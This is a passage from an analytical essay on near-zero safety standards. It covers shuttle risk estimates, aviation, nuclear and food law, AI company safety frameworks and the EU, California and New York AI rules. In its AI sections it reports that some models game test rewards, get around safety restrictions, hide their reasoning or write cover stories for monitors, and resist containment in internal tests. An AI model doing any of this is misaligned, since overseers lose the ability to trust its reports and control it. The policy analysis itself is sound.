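The numbers appear in *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by the accident investigation company Neucom. The nine companies with a zero policy had four deaths and 214 major injuries, or about seven serious accidents per £1 billion of turnover. The 11 without one had no deaths and 135 major injuries, or about six per £1 billion. Even if every accident were independent of the others, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates would run from roughly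 0.94 to 1.45, so there may be no difference. The difference in deaths could also be chance. If a zero policy had no effect, all four deaths would still fall in the first group about one time in nine, because those companies did more of the work.

Sherratt and Dainty also sorted the companies by what they said on their websites. Neucom believes that three of the four deaths happened at a single contractor, Laing O'Rourke, whose board had signed up to a zero program that many of its sites may not have followed. Neucom favors zero targets, provided that companies also manage the risks properly, but its objection is sound regardless, because a website can't show whether workers are under pressure to hide an injury.

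If people under a zero policy had reported fewer of their injuries, that would have pushed the result the other way, by making their companies look safer than the others. Deaths and amputations are also much harder to hide than sprained backs. The study is therefore mainly evidence against large benefits from zero policies, and provides almost no evidence about whether they lead people to hide injuries.

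### One in 100,000

Managers can also report a far lower risk than their own staff believe. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lower ones. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

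The record of earlier rockets pointed to a much higher risk. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might get the rate below one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Someone had apparently used the target as the estimate, and Feynman asked whether the statement meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

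People also disagreed about the shuttle's three main engines.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were much closer to management than to the other engineers, so the division wasn't simply between honest engineers and deluded managers. Feynman made his own rough calculation. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, three of them in the second half of that period. If the next 250,000 seconds brought just one surprise, and each mission used an engine for 500 seconds, the chance per engine per mission would be

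500 / 250,000 = 1/500.

That left out the problems engineers already knew about and hadn't solved.

NASA had also treated near misses as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the solid rockets' joints, on one flight to a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

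Later estimates of the risk were higher than the engineers'. A NASA study reported by collectSPACE put it at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger disaster. These figures may be too high, since they imply only a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a disaster. But two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, a rate of about one in 68, which is far higher than one in 100,000.

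It is less clear that a near-certain target was to blame. Feynman couldn't tell whether management exaggerated for its own benefit or for outsiders', and NASA had other reasons for optimism, including its flight schedule and need for public support. Officials had also said they preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. If NASA had been required to derive its estimate from recorded failures, it could hardly have arrived at one in 100,000. The case is therefore a better argument for making people show their calculations than for abandoning numbers.

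### Deciding what counts as a failure

Feynman's appendix also describes how NASA relaxed its rules for the engines' turbine blades. NASA had originally followed an FAA practice that required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time engineers wanted to certify. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in many blades, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest time at which anyone had found a crack. About two-thirds of the sets run for longer had cracks, and later experiments produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds.

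NASA then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only completely broken blades. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman writes. Cracks became a maintenance problem that NASA could manage by inspecting the blades between flights.

He concedes that changing the definition may have been right. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken off. Engineers sometimes need to change definitions as they learn more, and a rule against doing so would force them to treat harmless flaws as disasters. But nobody knew that cracks would always grow slowly enough to be safe, and the definition changed just when the old one had become inconvenient.

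Classification also matters in aviation. If an airliner manufacturer rates a failure as "major" instead of "catastrophic", the FAA's guidance lets it happen 10,000 times as often, and the single-failure rule no longer applies to it. Boeing rated the unintended activation of MCAS, 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down, as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would respond correctly in time. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

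Boeing's engineers may have sincerely believed their assumptions about pilots. If so, the crashes show how much can depend on a severity rating, but they don't show that the strict limit on catastrophic failures tempted anyone to choose a milder rating. Applying the same limit to every severity would remove that temptation, but it would also hold a broken entertainment screen to the same standard as a broken wing. Regulators would do better to require outside review of any rating that takes a hazard out of the strictest category.

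### What AI companies put in numbers

AI companies have little experience with near-certain numerical targets, because hardly any have set one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight companies had published by late 2025 with the European Union's code of practice for AI, which asks for measurable risk thresholds. It found no safety framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Of the other five, only xAI set numerical limits on test results. Its model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and could be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

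xAI's two limits are far from requiring near-certainty. A model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would meet the limit for that test. The Future of Life Institute also says that xAI tied neither limit to a particular threat or safeguard. Passing a short test would prove little, because a model that answers two of 100 restricted questions could still have a true answer rate of about 6%. If a model answered two questions, testers would need to have asked at least 124 to rule out a rate above 5% at 95% confidence.

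The others mostly described their thresholds in words. Anthropic and OpenAI each had one quantitative benchmark, for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's standard for protection against misuse required safeguards robust to persistent attempts but set no maximum success rate for attackers. The company said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it shared its list of worrying abilities only with selected organizations.

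Thresholds stated in words rather than numbers give a company more room to classify its own model. Under Meta's three-level framework, the company would release a model that gave attackers no significant help, withhold one that gave significant help, and stop developing one that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model no longer meets the strictest threshold once a competitor's model, or a combination of older tools, can do the same thing. Meta's strictest level could then stop applying to a model that is no less dangerous than before. There is a reasonable case for this, since stopping one developer achieves less when others offer the same ability, but it also means that Meta's rule can loosen because a competitor was reckless.

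All these frameworks date from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own. Karnofsky's testimony about Anthropic's old policy is still the best evidence that a strict target distorts classification at an AI company. Official conclusions that go beyond the evidence are better documented, since METR found one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But that report came after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a strict target can't be the only cause of such conclusions.

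Evidence about unreported failures still comes almost entirely from other fields. Anthropic itself published the 11-month lapse in its weapons filters. No one has done the equivalent of Probst's study for an AI company by comparing its public list of failures with an independent record of the same events. Until someone does, outsiders can't tell whether a short list of incidents means few incidents or poor reporting.

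The models may create a similar problem. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that models trained with rewards for passing tests become better at gaming those rewards, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers she cites say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" that satisfies the people monitoring them. A company could then report a very low failure rate in good faith because its monitors had missed the failures.

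### Keeping the model inside the company

A company can comply with a strict rule about release by building the model and not releasing it. Mills, who writes for Axios, reports from more than two dozen sources that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources say these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

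Limiting a model to internal use removes some dangers. A terrorist can't ask for help from a model that only employees can use, and a company can watch a few thousand staff more closely than a billion customers. If the main fear is misuse by outsiders, withholding a model probably prevents most of the harm, as long as nobody steals it.

Withholding a model from release does much less about a model that acts against its developers' intentions, because the model is still running, often with access to the company's code and computers. Its developers may also use it to build the next model. Mills says that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Controls inside a company can also be looser than those for customers, as with the internal setting that had switched off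 Anthropic's weapons filters.

In an example with invented numbers, releasing a model would add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe through misuse, and using it inside the company would add another 0.5%. A ban on release cuts the total from 1.5% to 0.5%. But if the company then uses the computing power it would have sold to customers for its own research, and the internal risk triples, the total returns to 1.5%. Under the release rule, this would still count as a complete success, because the company released nothing dangerous.

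Outsiders would also know less about the danger. Customers and independent researchers find many of a model's faults after release, and they can't test a model they don't know exists. Companies might still sell some of the benefits. Mills describes one option in which they keep the strongest models in-house and give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics or business.

Nobody has shown that strict rules are already moving risk inside labs in this way. Mills's sources are anonymous, she doesn't say how many employees share their view, and the debate she describes comes from fear of the models, not from a regulator's limit. Some employees also told her they fear executives will put profit before safety, which would be a reason to release a dangerous model rather than keep it in-house.

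In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

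If Anthropic is right about this, a rule should apply before a model is finished. Some of the 2025 frameworks already covered more than release. OpenAI's and Meta's both called for a halt to development at their highest level. At the level below, Meta's only required the company to withhold the model from the public. If a regulator adopted that lower level as the legal limit, it could not control what the company did with a model it had withheld.

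## What near-zero standards did in aviation, nuclear power and food law

Airliners very rarely crash, and their manufacturers work under a limit of one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours. Reactors and food additives have also had near-zero standards for decades, with more mixed results, so we can't conclude from aviation alone that the limit made airliners safe or that AI needs one like it.

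### Why airliners rarely crash

In *Rational Accidents* (2023), the sociologist John Downer argues that nobody could have established the reliability of airliners in advance, because tests and models always differ from real use and engineers have to judge which differences matter. To certify a jet engine, for example, they fire dead birds into it while it runs, and they have to choose the number, weight and speed of the birds. A slightly unrealistic test may not matter if a machine is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, but if the limit is once in a billion hours, even a small misjudgment could make the reliability estimate wrong.

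Yet jetliners appear to achieve this "impossible" reliability. Downer attributes this to how the industry behaves over decades. Manufacturers change designs slowly, so the service record of earlier airliners is a good guide to how a new one will perform. When an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the pressure safely. They hadn't expected many tiny cracks along a row of rivets to join up, as they did after almost 90,000 flights. Downer considers some accidents of this kind unavoidable, because the engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to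 be false.

Other industries can't easily learn this way. Jetliners fly more hours in three or four years than all the world's power reactors have run since the 1950s. Yet jetliners have flown only around two billion hours in total, less than the three billion failure-free hours needed to confirm that a single kind of failure stays within its limit.

Concorde, whose certification produced the one-in-a-billion figure, fits Downer's argument. It was unlike any other airliner, and airlines flew only 14 of them. It had one fatal crash, in 2000, in fewer than 100,000 flights, while other jetliners averaged roughly one fatal crash per million flights or fewer. A single crash is weak evidence, but the one-in-a-billion limit didn't make up for the lack of experience.

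The best reply to Downer is that a limit can improve a design even if nobody can verify that the design meets it. Suppose an aircraft can't be steered without hydraulic pressure, and each hydraulic system fails once in 10,000 hours. If failures are independent, two systems fail together once in 100 million hours, which misses the limit. Three fail together once in a trillion hours, which meets it, so the designer has to install a third system. The designer also has to list the ways the aircraft could be lost, which may reveal a weakness that no test would have found.

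But the calculation can leave out a single cause that makes several systems fail together. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered toward Sioux City, Iowa, using the thrust of the other two engines, but more than 100 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. Manufacturers then added a valve to stop all the fluid from escaping. The limit had encouraged redundancy, but the crash showed that the redundancy was inadequate when one event could damage every system. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines how much regulators rely on redundancy when they judge complex systems.

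The limit has stayed about the same for decades while the rate of fatal crashes has fallen more than tenfold, so the limit alone can't explain most of the improvement. The practices around it can also get worse. Boeing was working under the same limit as before when a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, called the blowout an anomaly "with ominous implications" because simple manufacturing or maintenance errors so rarely endanger a flight.

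The FAA has also used looser limits that it could check. In 1985 it began letting some twin-engine airliners fly up to two hours from the nearest suitable airport, provided their engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours. In 1988 it began allowing three hours, with a limit of one shutdown in 50,000 hours. A hundred such aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulate 600,000 engine-hours a year, so a regulator can soon tell whether an engine meets the limit. The FAA gave airlines more freedom as evidence of the engines' reliability grew, which is probably a better model for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure.

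### What the Reactor Safety Study got right

Nuclear engineers had far less experience to draw on, so they tried to calculate the risk. The US government began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972. Its analysts started with an event such as a broken pipe and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They used failure rates for individual parts to estimate that the chance of a core melting was about one in 20,000 per reactor-year at the two plants they studied.

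When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final report in October 1975, its press release put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study, and so did members of Congress. The commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

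Lewis's group couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were often inadequate, the analysts couldn't quantify failures with a shared cause, and some of their statistics were questionable. The analysts had also evaded some valid criticisms of the draft. The group especially criticized the executive summary for understating the consequences of accidents. Lewis said it was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary.

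Lewis's group still called the study a substantial advance and its method the best available, given adequate data. The NRC (1979) accepted both the criticism and the praise in its policy statement of January 18. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method, and told staff they could use the estimates to compare designs but not as the main basis for a decision. News reports described this as a retreat, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* said the government had admitted that some of its reassurance "was unfounded", though the NRC told one correspondent that it "has not withdrawn support" for the study.

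Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident therefore improved the method's reputation. In 1988 the NRC asked every American plant to look for its own weak points, and most used similar calculations to do so.

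The estimate itself has done less well, though how badly depends on what one counts. The table compares it with about 20,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide, a quarter of them in the United States.

| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American light-water plants (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
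| Major accidents worldwide (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors in those accidents (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Adding five cases of fuel damage in early power reactors | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | Below 1 in a million |

The last row adds Fermi 1 near Detroit, Lucens in Switzerland, Bohunice A1 in Czechoslovakia and two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France. One can call Three Mile Island bad luck by counting only American plants, but a count of every damaged core leads to the conclusion that the estimate was far too low.

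The study examined two American plants, so it is fair to object to testing its estimate against a Soviet design like Chernobyl's or Swiss and French prototypes. The last column also assumes that reactors fail independently, but one tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima. Still, shared failures matter to anyone who lives near several reactors, and after each accident it is suspiciously easy to find a reason not to count it. The second row seems the fairest test of how often something goes badly wrong, and the third of how many cores are lost. In both, the observed rate is at least three times the estimate.

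American nuclear plants have not run long enough to confirm that they meet the guideline of one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years. They have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core damage event, which is only enough to rule out rates above about one in 1,500. Confirming that they meet the guideline would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or more than 300 years for the present fleet.

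The containment building at Three Mile Island limited the harm by keeping in most of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable structure. American regulators required containment because they assumed that the core might fail, however unlikely that seemed, and this requirement protected people nearby more than any estimate of the probability did.

### Banning any dose

American food law went further and banned some substances at any dose. In 1958, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed traces of a carcinogenic pesticide called Aramite in food, Congressman James Delaney wanted the door to carcinogens in food "slammed shut and locked". Under the clause named after him, no additive is considered safe if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical rule for color additives in 1960. These bans were reasonable at the time because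 scientists couldn't identify a safe dose of a carcinogen.

Merrill (1988) recounts in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that chemists in 1955 usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. By the late 1970s, they could routinely measure some substances in parts per trillion. Toxicologists also found many more chemicals that caused cancer in animals. The clause therefore threatened a growing number of products that were no more dangerous than before.

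Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, found that the agency had relied on the Delaney Clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. The agency could avoid applying the clause because the law did not count some substances as additives, including many already in use, and because FDA scientists decided which animal tests were valid and which tumors counted. But the agency also received few applications for additives known to cause cancer. Some companies may have dropped such additives before applying, in which case the clause did more good than the four refusals suggest.

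In 1986 the FDA openly tried to exempt trivial risks, proposing to treat any risk below one in a million as no risk. It approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel put the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red.

That cutoff is very low for one person but less obviously trivial for a country. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used a dye for life, a one-in-a-million risk would have meant 240 cancers. The upper estimate for the red dye would have meant about 27 cancers, and the upper estimate for the orange dye would have meant about a one-in-80 chance of a single case.

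In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit overturned the approvals. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, comparing a one-in-a-million risk to eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days. But they concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had left no room for exceptions. They thought such a strict rule made some sense for colors, since legislators had seen little value in them and could change the law.

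They also saw that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer that couldn't use a dye with a one-in-20-million lifetime risk of cancer might switch to one that was toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. The second dye could be legal because the absolute ban covered only carcinogens.

After the lawsuit began, the FDA argued instead that a dye could cause cancer in laboratory animals without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. According to Merrill, the Justice Department reportedly insisted that the FDA's commissioner withdraw his earlier statements that the dyes induced cancer. NASA had similarly stopped counting cracked turbine blades as failures, but in the FDA's case a court could compare the old and new definitions, and it rejected the change.

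The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the same problem in regulating pesticides. A pesticide on raw food was legal if its benefits justified the risk, but if the residue became more concentrated during processing, the Delaney Clause applied. In 1988 the EPA decided to tolerate negligible risks and kept its approvals for four carcinogenic pesticides in foods such as raisins and tomato products. The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), saying only Congress could change the rule. EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might now face a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*.

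The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) had already estimated what different rules would achieve, using 28 pesticides that caused or might cause tumors.

| Rule | Share of the estimated cancer risk removed |
|---|---|
| No such pesticide on any food | 100% |
| None on processed food, or on the raw form of the same crops | 55% |
| At most a one-in-a-million risk from each pesticide on each crop | 98% |
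| The same limit, counting only the processed forms | 35% |

The second rule is the closest to the Delaney Clause as the EPA would have applied it. It removed much less risk than the one-in-a-million limit because it did not cover meat, milk or the many fruits and vegetables that had no processed form. The one-in-a-million limit was looser but covered all food, and it removed 98% of the risk while canceling only 32% of the approvals. Banning one fungicide at a time could increase the risk, because farmers might switch to a worse one.

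These estimates are rough because the committee assumed that every residue was at the legal maximum. It warned readers to look at the general pattern rather than particular figures. But the pattern shows clearly enough that a zero-risk standard for part of the food supply was worse than a near-zero standard for all of it.

The Los Angeles Times opinion article *'Negligible Risk' Is Still Much Too Great* (1989) blamed the government's failure to apply the clause, not the clause itself, for leaving the public unprotected. Enforcement was slow. GAO noted in 1994 that the EPA had proposed revoking the processed-food approvals named in the court case, but had not revoked approvals for the same pesticides on raw crops.

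In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required them to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" in both raw and processed food. For cancer, regulators generally took this to mean an added lifetime risk below one in a million. The FDA already used the phrase for additives in general and had never taken it to mean zero risk, according to Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985). The new law was looser than the clause for processed food but stricter for raw food, where regulators had previously weighed the risk against the pesticide's benefits.

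The clause still covers other additives and colors. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. It said it was acting "as a matter of law". It also said the dye caused cancer through a mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence didn't support claims that it put people at risk. The ban was supposed to be automatic, but it came almost four decades after the court ruled on the other two dyes in 1987, when Red No. 3 was already awaiting a final decision.

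### Do strict standards mean fewer standards?

In 1981, the policy analyst John Mendeloff argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* that regulators issue fewer standards when each one has to be very strict. Strict rules need more evidence, provoke more lawsuits and cost more, so regulators leave other dangers unregulated.

An invented example shows how strict rules may prevent fewer deaths than looser ones if an agency can issue fewer of them. Suppose there are 100 chemicals that each kill 100 workers a year, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. Each year, an agency can issue either one rule that cuts exposure to one chemical by 95%, or five rules that each cut exposure to a different chemical by 50%. In the first year, the strict rule prevents 95 deaths and the five looser ones prevent 250. After 20 years, the looser program has covered every chemical and prevents 5,000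 deaths a year, while the strict one prevents 1,900. The strict program prevents more deaths per year from year 53, but its cumulative total doesn't catch up until year 94.

The example assumes that no new chemicals appear and that the agency never returns to tighten a loose rule. Changing either assumption would favor the looser program further. The strict program would look better if the agency could issue nearly as many strict rules as loose ones, but whether it can is the main point in dispute.

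Mendeloff's evidence came mostly from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, and from the EPA. OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single rule, while government scientists had recommended more than 30 other new or lower exposure limits. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to set limits for hazardous pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", regardless of cost, which might have meant a limit of zero for a carcinogen. The EPA had regulated four such pollutants. It took almost three years to act on vinyl chloride after learning that it caused cancer in people, partly because a literal reading of the law could have closed whole industries.

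The costs were also high. Preventing one cancer death cost about $20 million under OSHA's arsenic rule and $19 million under its benzene rule, compared with less than $200,000 under its asbestos rule. Industry challenged every major OSHA rule in court except the one for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. In that rule, OSHA hadn't demanded the lowest exposure that was technically possible.

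This evidence is consistent with the thesis but doesn't prove it, and Mendeloff said that the claim about lost health benefits rested on "a much weaker empirical case" than the theory. The small number of rules could have other causes. In *Reorienting OSHA*, Shapiro and McGarity point to scarce scientists, frequent changes of leadership, poor management, and legal and political obstacles. They add that no health and safety agency had regulated more than three controversial chemicals in a year.

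Incentives also explain why companies fought OSHA so hard. A company that needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a product loses money while it waits, so it has a reason to provide data. A company that OSHA wants to regulate is already operating and saves money while the rule is delayed, so it has a reason to fight even a moderately strict one.

OSHA later tried something close to Mendeloff's remedy. In 1989 it reviewed its limits for 428 substances at once, mostly using levels that other organizations had already recommended. It left 51 unchanged and raised one, according to OSHA (1993). Unions and companies sued, and the Eleventh Circuit threw out the whole package in *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992) because OSHA hadn't supported it with enough evidence. Less demanding limits therefore don't help much if the law still requires the agency to justify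 each one separately.

Two later reforms are better evidence for Mendeloff's argument. By 1990 the EPA had regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants. Congress then named 189 and told the agency to base its first round of standards on what the cleanest plants already achieved. The EPA issued nearly 100 standards over the next 14 years. The 1996 pesticide law required the EPA to review almost 10,000 existing residue limits within ten years, and the agency nearly finished on time. But both laws also set deadlines, which may have mattered as much as the change in strictness, so the safest conclusion is that regulators get more done under achievable standards with deadlines than under absolute standards without them.

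### What AI has in common with these industries

AI companies have some of aviation's advantages in learning from common failures. They see billions of conversations and could learn a great deal from false refusals or successful prompt injections. But they change their models much faster than Boeing changes its wing designs, and, unlike a plane crash, a harmful answer may go unnoticed unless someone keeps records and investigates. Downer warns that aviation's methods transfer poorly to other technologies, and this seems especially true of AI.

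A regulator could let a company give a new model wider powers only after the model has performed well with narrower ones, as the FAA did with twin-engine aircraft. An agent might have to handle a million small purchases before it could make large ones. This works only if failures in the first stage are tolerable and resemble those in the next. A model that behaves well with little power might behave differently with more.

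For failures too severe to learn from, reactor containment is a more useful precedent than the twin-engine rules or the reactor risk estimate. Regulators can require physical or software barriers that don't depend on the model behaving well, and inspectors can check that the barriers are in place. But engineers knew roughly how much pressure a containment building had to withstand, whereas nobody knows what a barrier would have to withstand from an AI system that might try to escape.

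An absolute ban on models that could ever give a certain kind of dangerous answer would run into the same problem the Delaney Clause did as instruments improved. As testers got better, they would find a dangerous answer in more and more models, including ones that had been in use for years. Companies would then have a reason to test less, and regulators would have a reason to argue about what counts as dangerous. The pressure to find an exemption would also be much greater than it was for lipstick dyes, because people would be giving up something far more valuable.

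A ban could still work for a narrow use that people can easily do without, if the regulator checks what they would use instead. If the safest company's model fails the rule and its customers switch to an untested one, the risk goes up. The rule would also need to make delay a problem for the company. A developer that can't release a model until it has produced the evidence has a reason to produce it quickly. If the regulator must instead prove that a released model is dangerous, it may spend years in court while people go on using the model.

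## How AI regulators have handled numerical limits

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far not set limits on how often an AI model may fail. The European Union's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all let companies write their own limits, while China's standard contains pass marks. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic and other companies as a foundation for regulation in the EU, California and New York.

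The firm numbers in these laws mainly determine which models the laws cover. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting warned that this threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They had written the rules with five to 15 companies in mind.

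California's threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times higher and may instead exclude capable models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations. If that count includes reinforcement learning, as California's definition does, most of those models aren't frontier models under the state's law, however capable they are.

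### Europe's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The code is a voluntary way to show that they have done so. Companies can use another method, and Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

A company that signs must describe and justify its own criteria for accepting each risk. It normally does this by defining tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of the model's abilities. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable under these criteria.

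Under the code, the company can state the risk either as a range of probabilities and costs in euros or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". It can therefore comply without saying whether it would accept a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe or only one in a million. The company is also asked to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The regulator can later compare that estimate with what happened.

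The European Commission's AI Office checks the company's work. It receives the full framework within five business days of the company confirming it, and a report on each model before it goes on the market. The report has to explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. A company that promised only to be "responsible" would break the code, because nobody can measure that. But a company could define a measurable tier that is much too lenient, and the AI Office would need considerable expertise to prove it. The experts who led the drafting wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

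The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, were due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to show whether the Commission will ever reject a company's criteria as too lenient, which will largely determine how strict the code is.

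### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

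SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Britain's criterion for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of one in 5,000 per year. SB 53 gives no frequency and requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material, so its numerical threshold covers severity but not likelihood.

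Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 15 times larger as a share of revenue. Legislators reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million in an earlier version, according to another analysis for the Legislature.

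California's attorney general enforces SB 53 but has no inspectors who routinely test models, so enforcement depends heavily on what companies and their employees report. The law protects some employees who disclose dangers, but amendments removed contractors from that protection. This could matter because Anthropic's weapons filters failed on platforms that contractors used, and contractors may be the first to notice such a failure.

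The amendments also removed risk assessments of models used only inside a company from the public reports. According to CalMatters, companies send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't request them under the state's records law. This protects trade secrets, but it also lets a company keep a model's risk out of public view by not releasing the model.

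New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a limit stated in words that courts would have had to interpret. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Companies will have to publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 New York can't yet enforce it.

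### Which promises a company can break

Suppose two companies have filters that fail against 2% of attackers. One promised in its framework to keep that figure below 1%, and the other promised "strong protection". Under SB 53, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although the public is equally safe with both. The first company's lawyers would probably advise it to remove the 1% limit from its framework.

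Anthropic's filter failure lasted until April 2026, overlapping with SB 53's first months. Whether such a failure breaks the law depends on what the company promised for the affected users in its framework. The attorney general would have a fairly simple case if the company promised working filters on every platform, but if it promised appropriate safeguards, it could argue that its safeguards were appropriate overall and that one setting was wrong.

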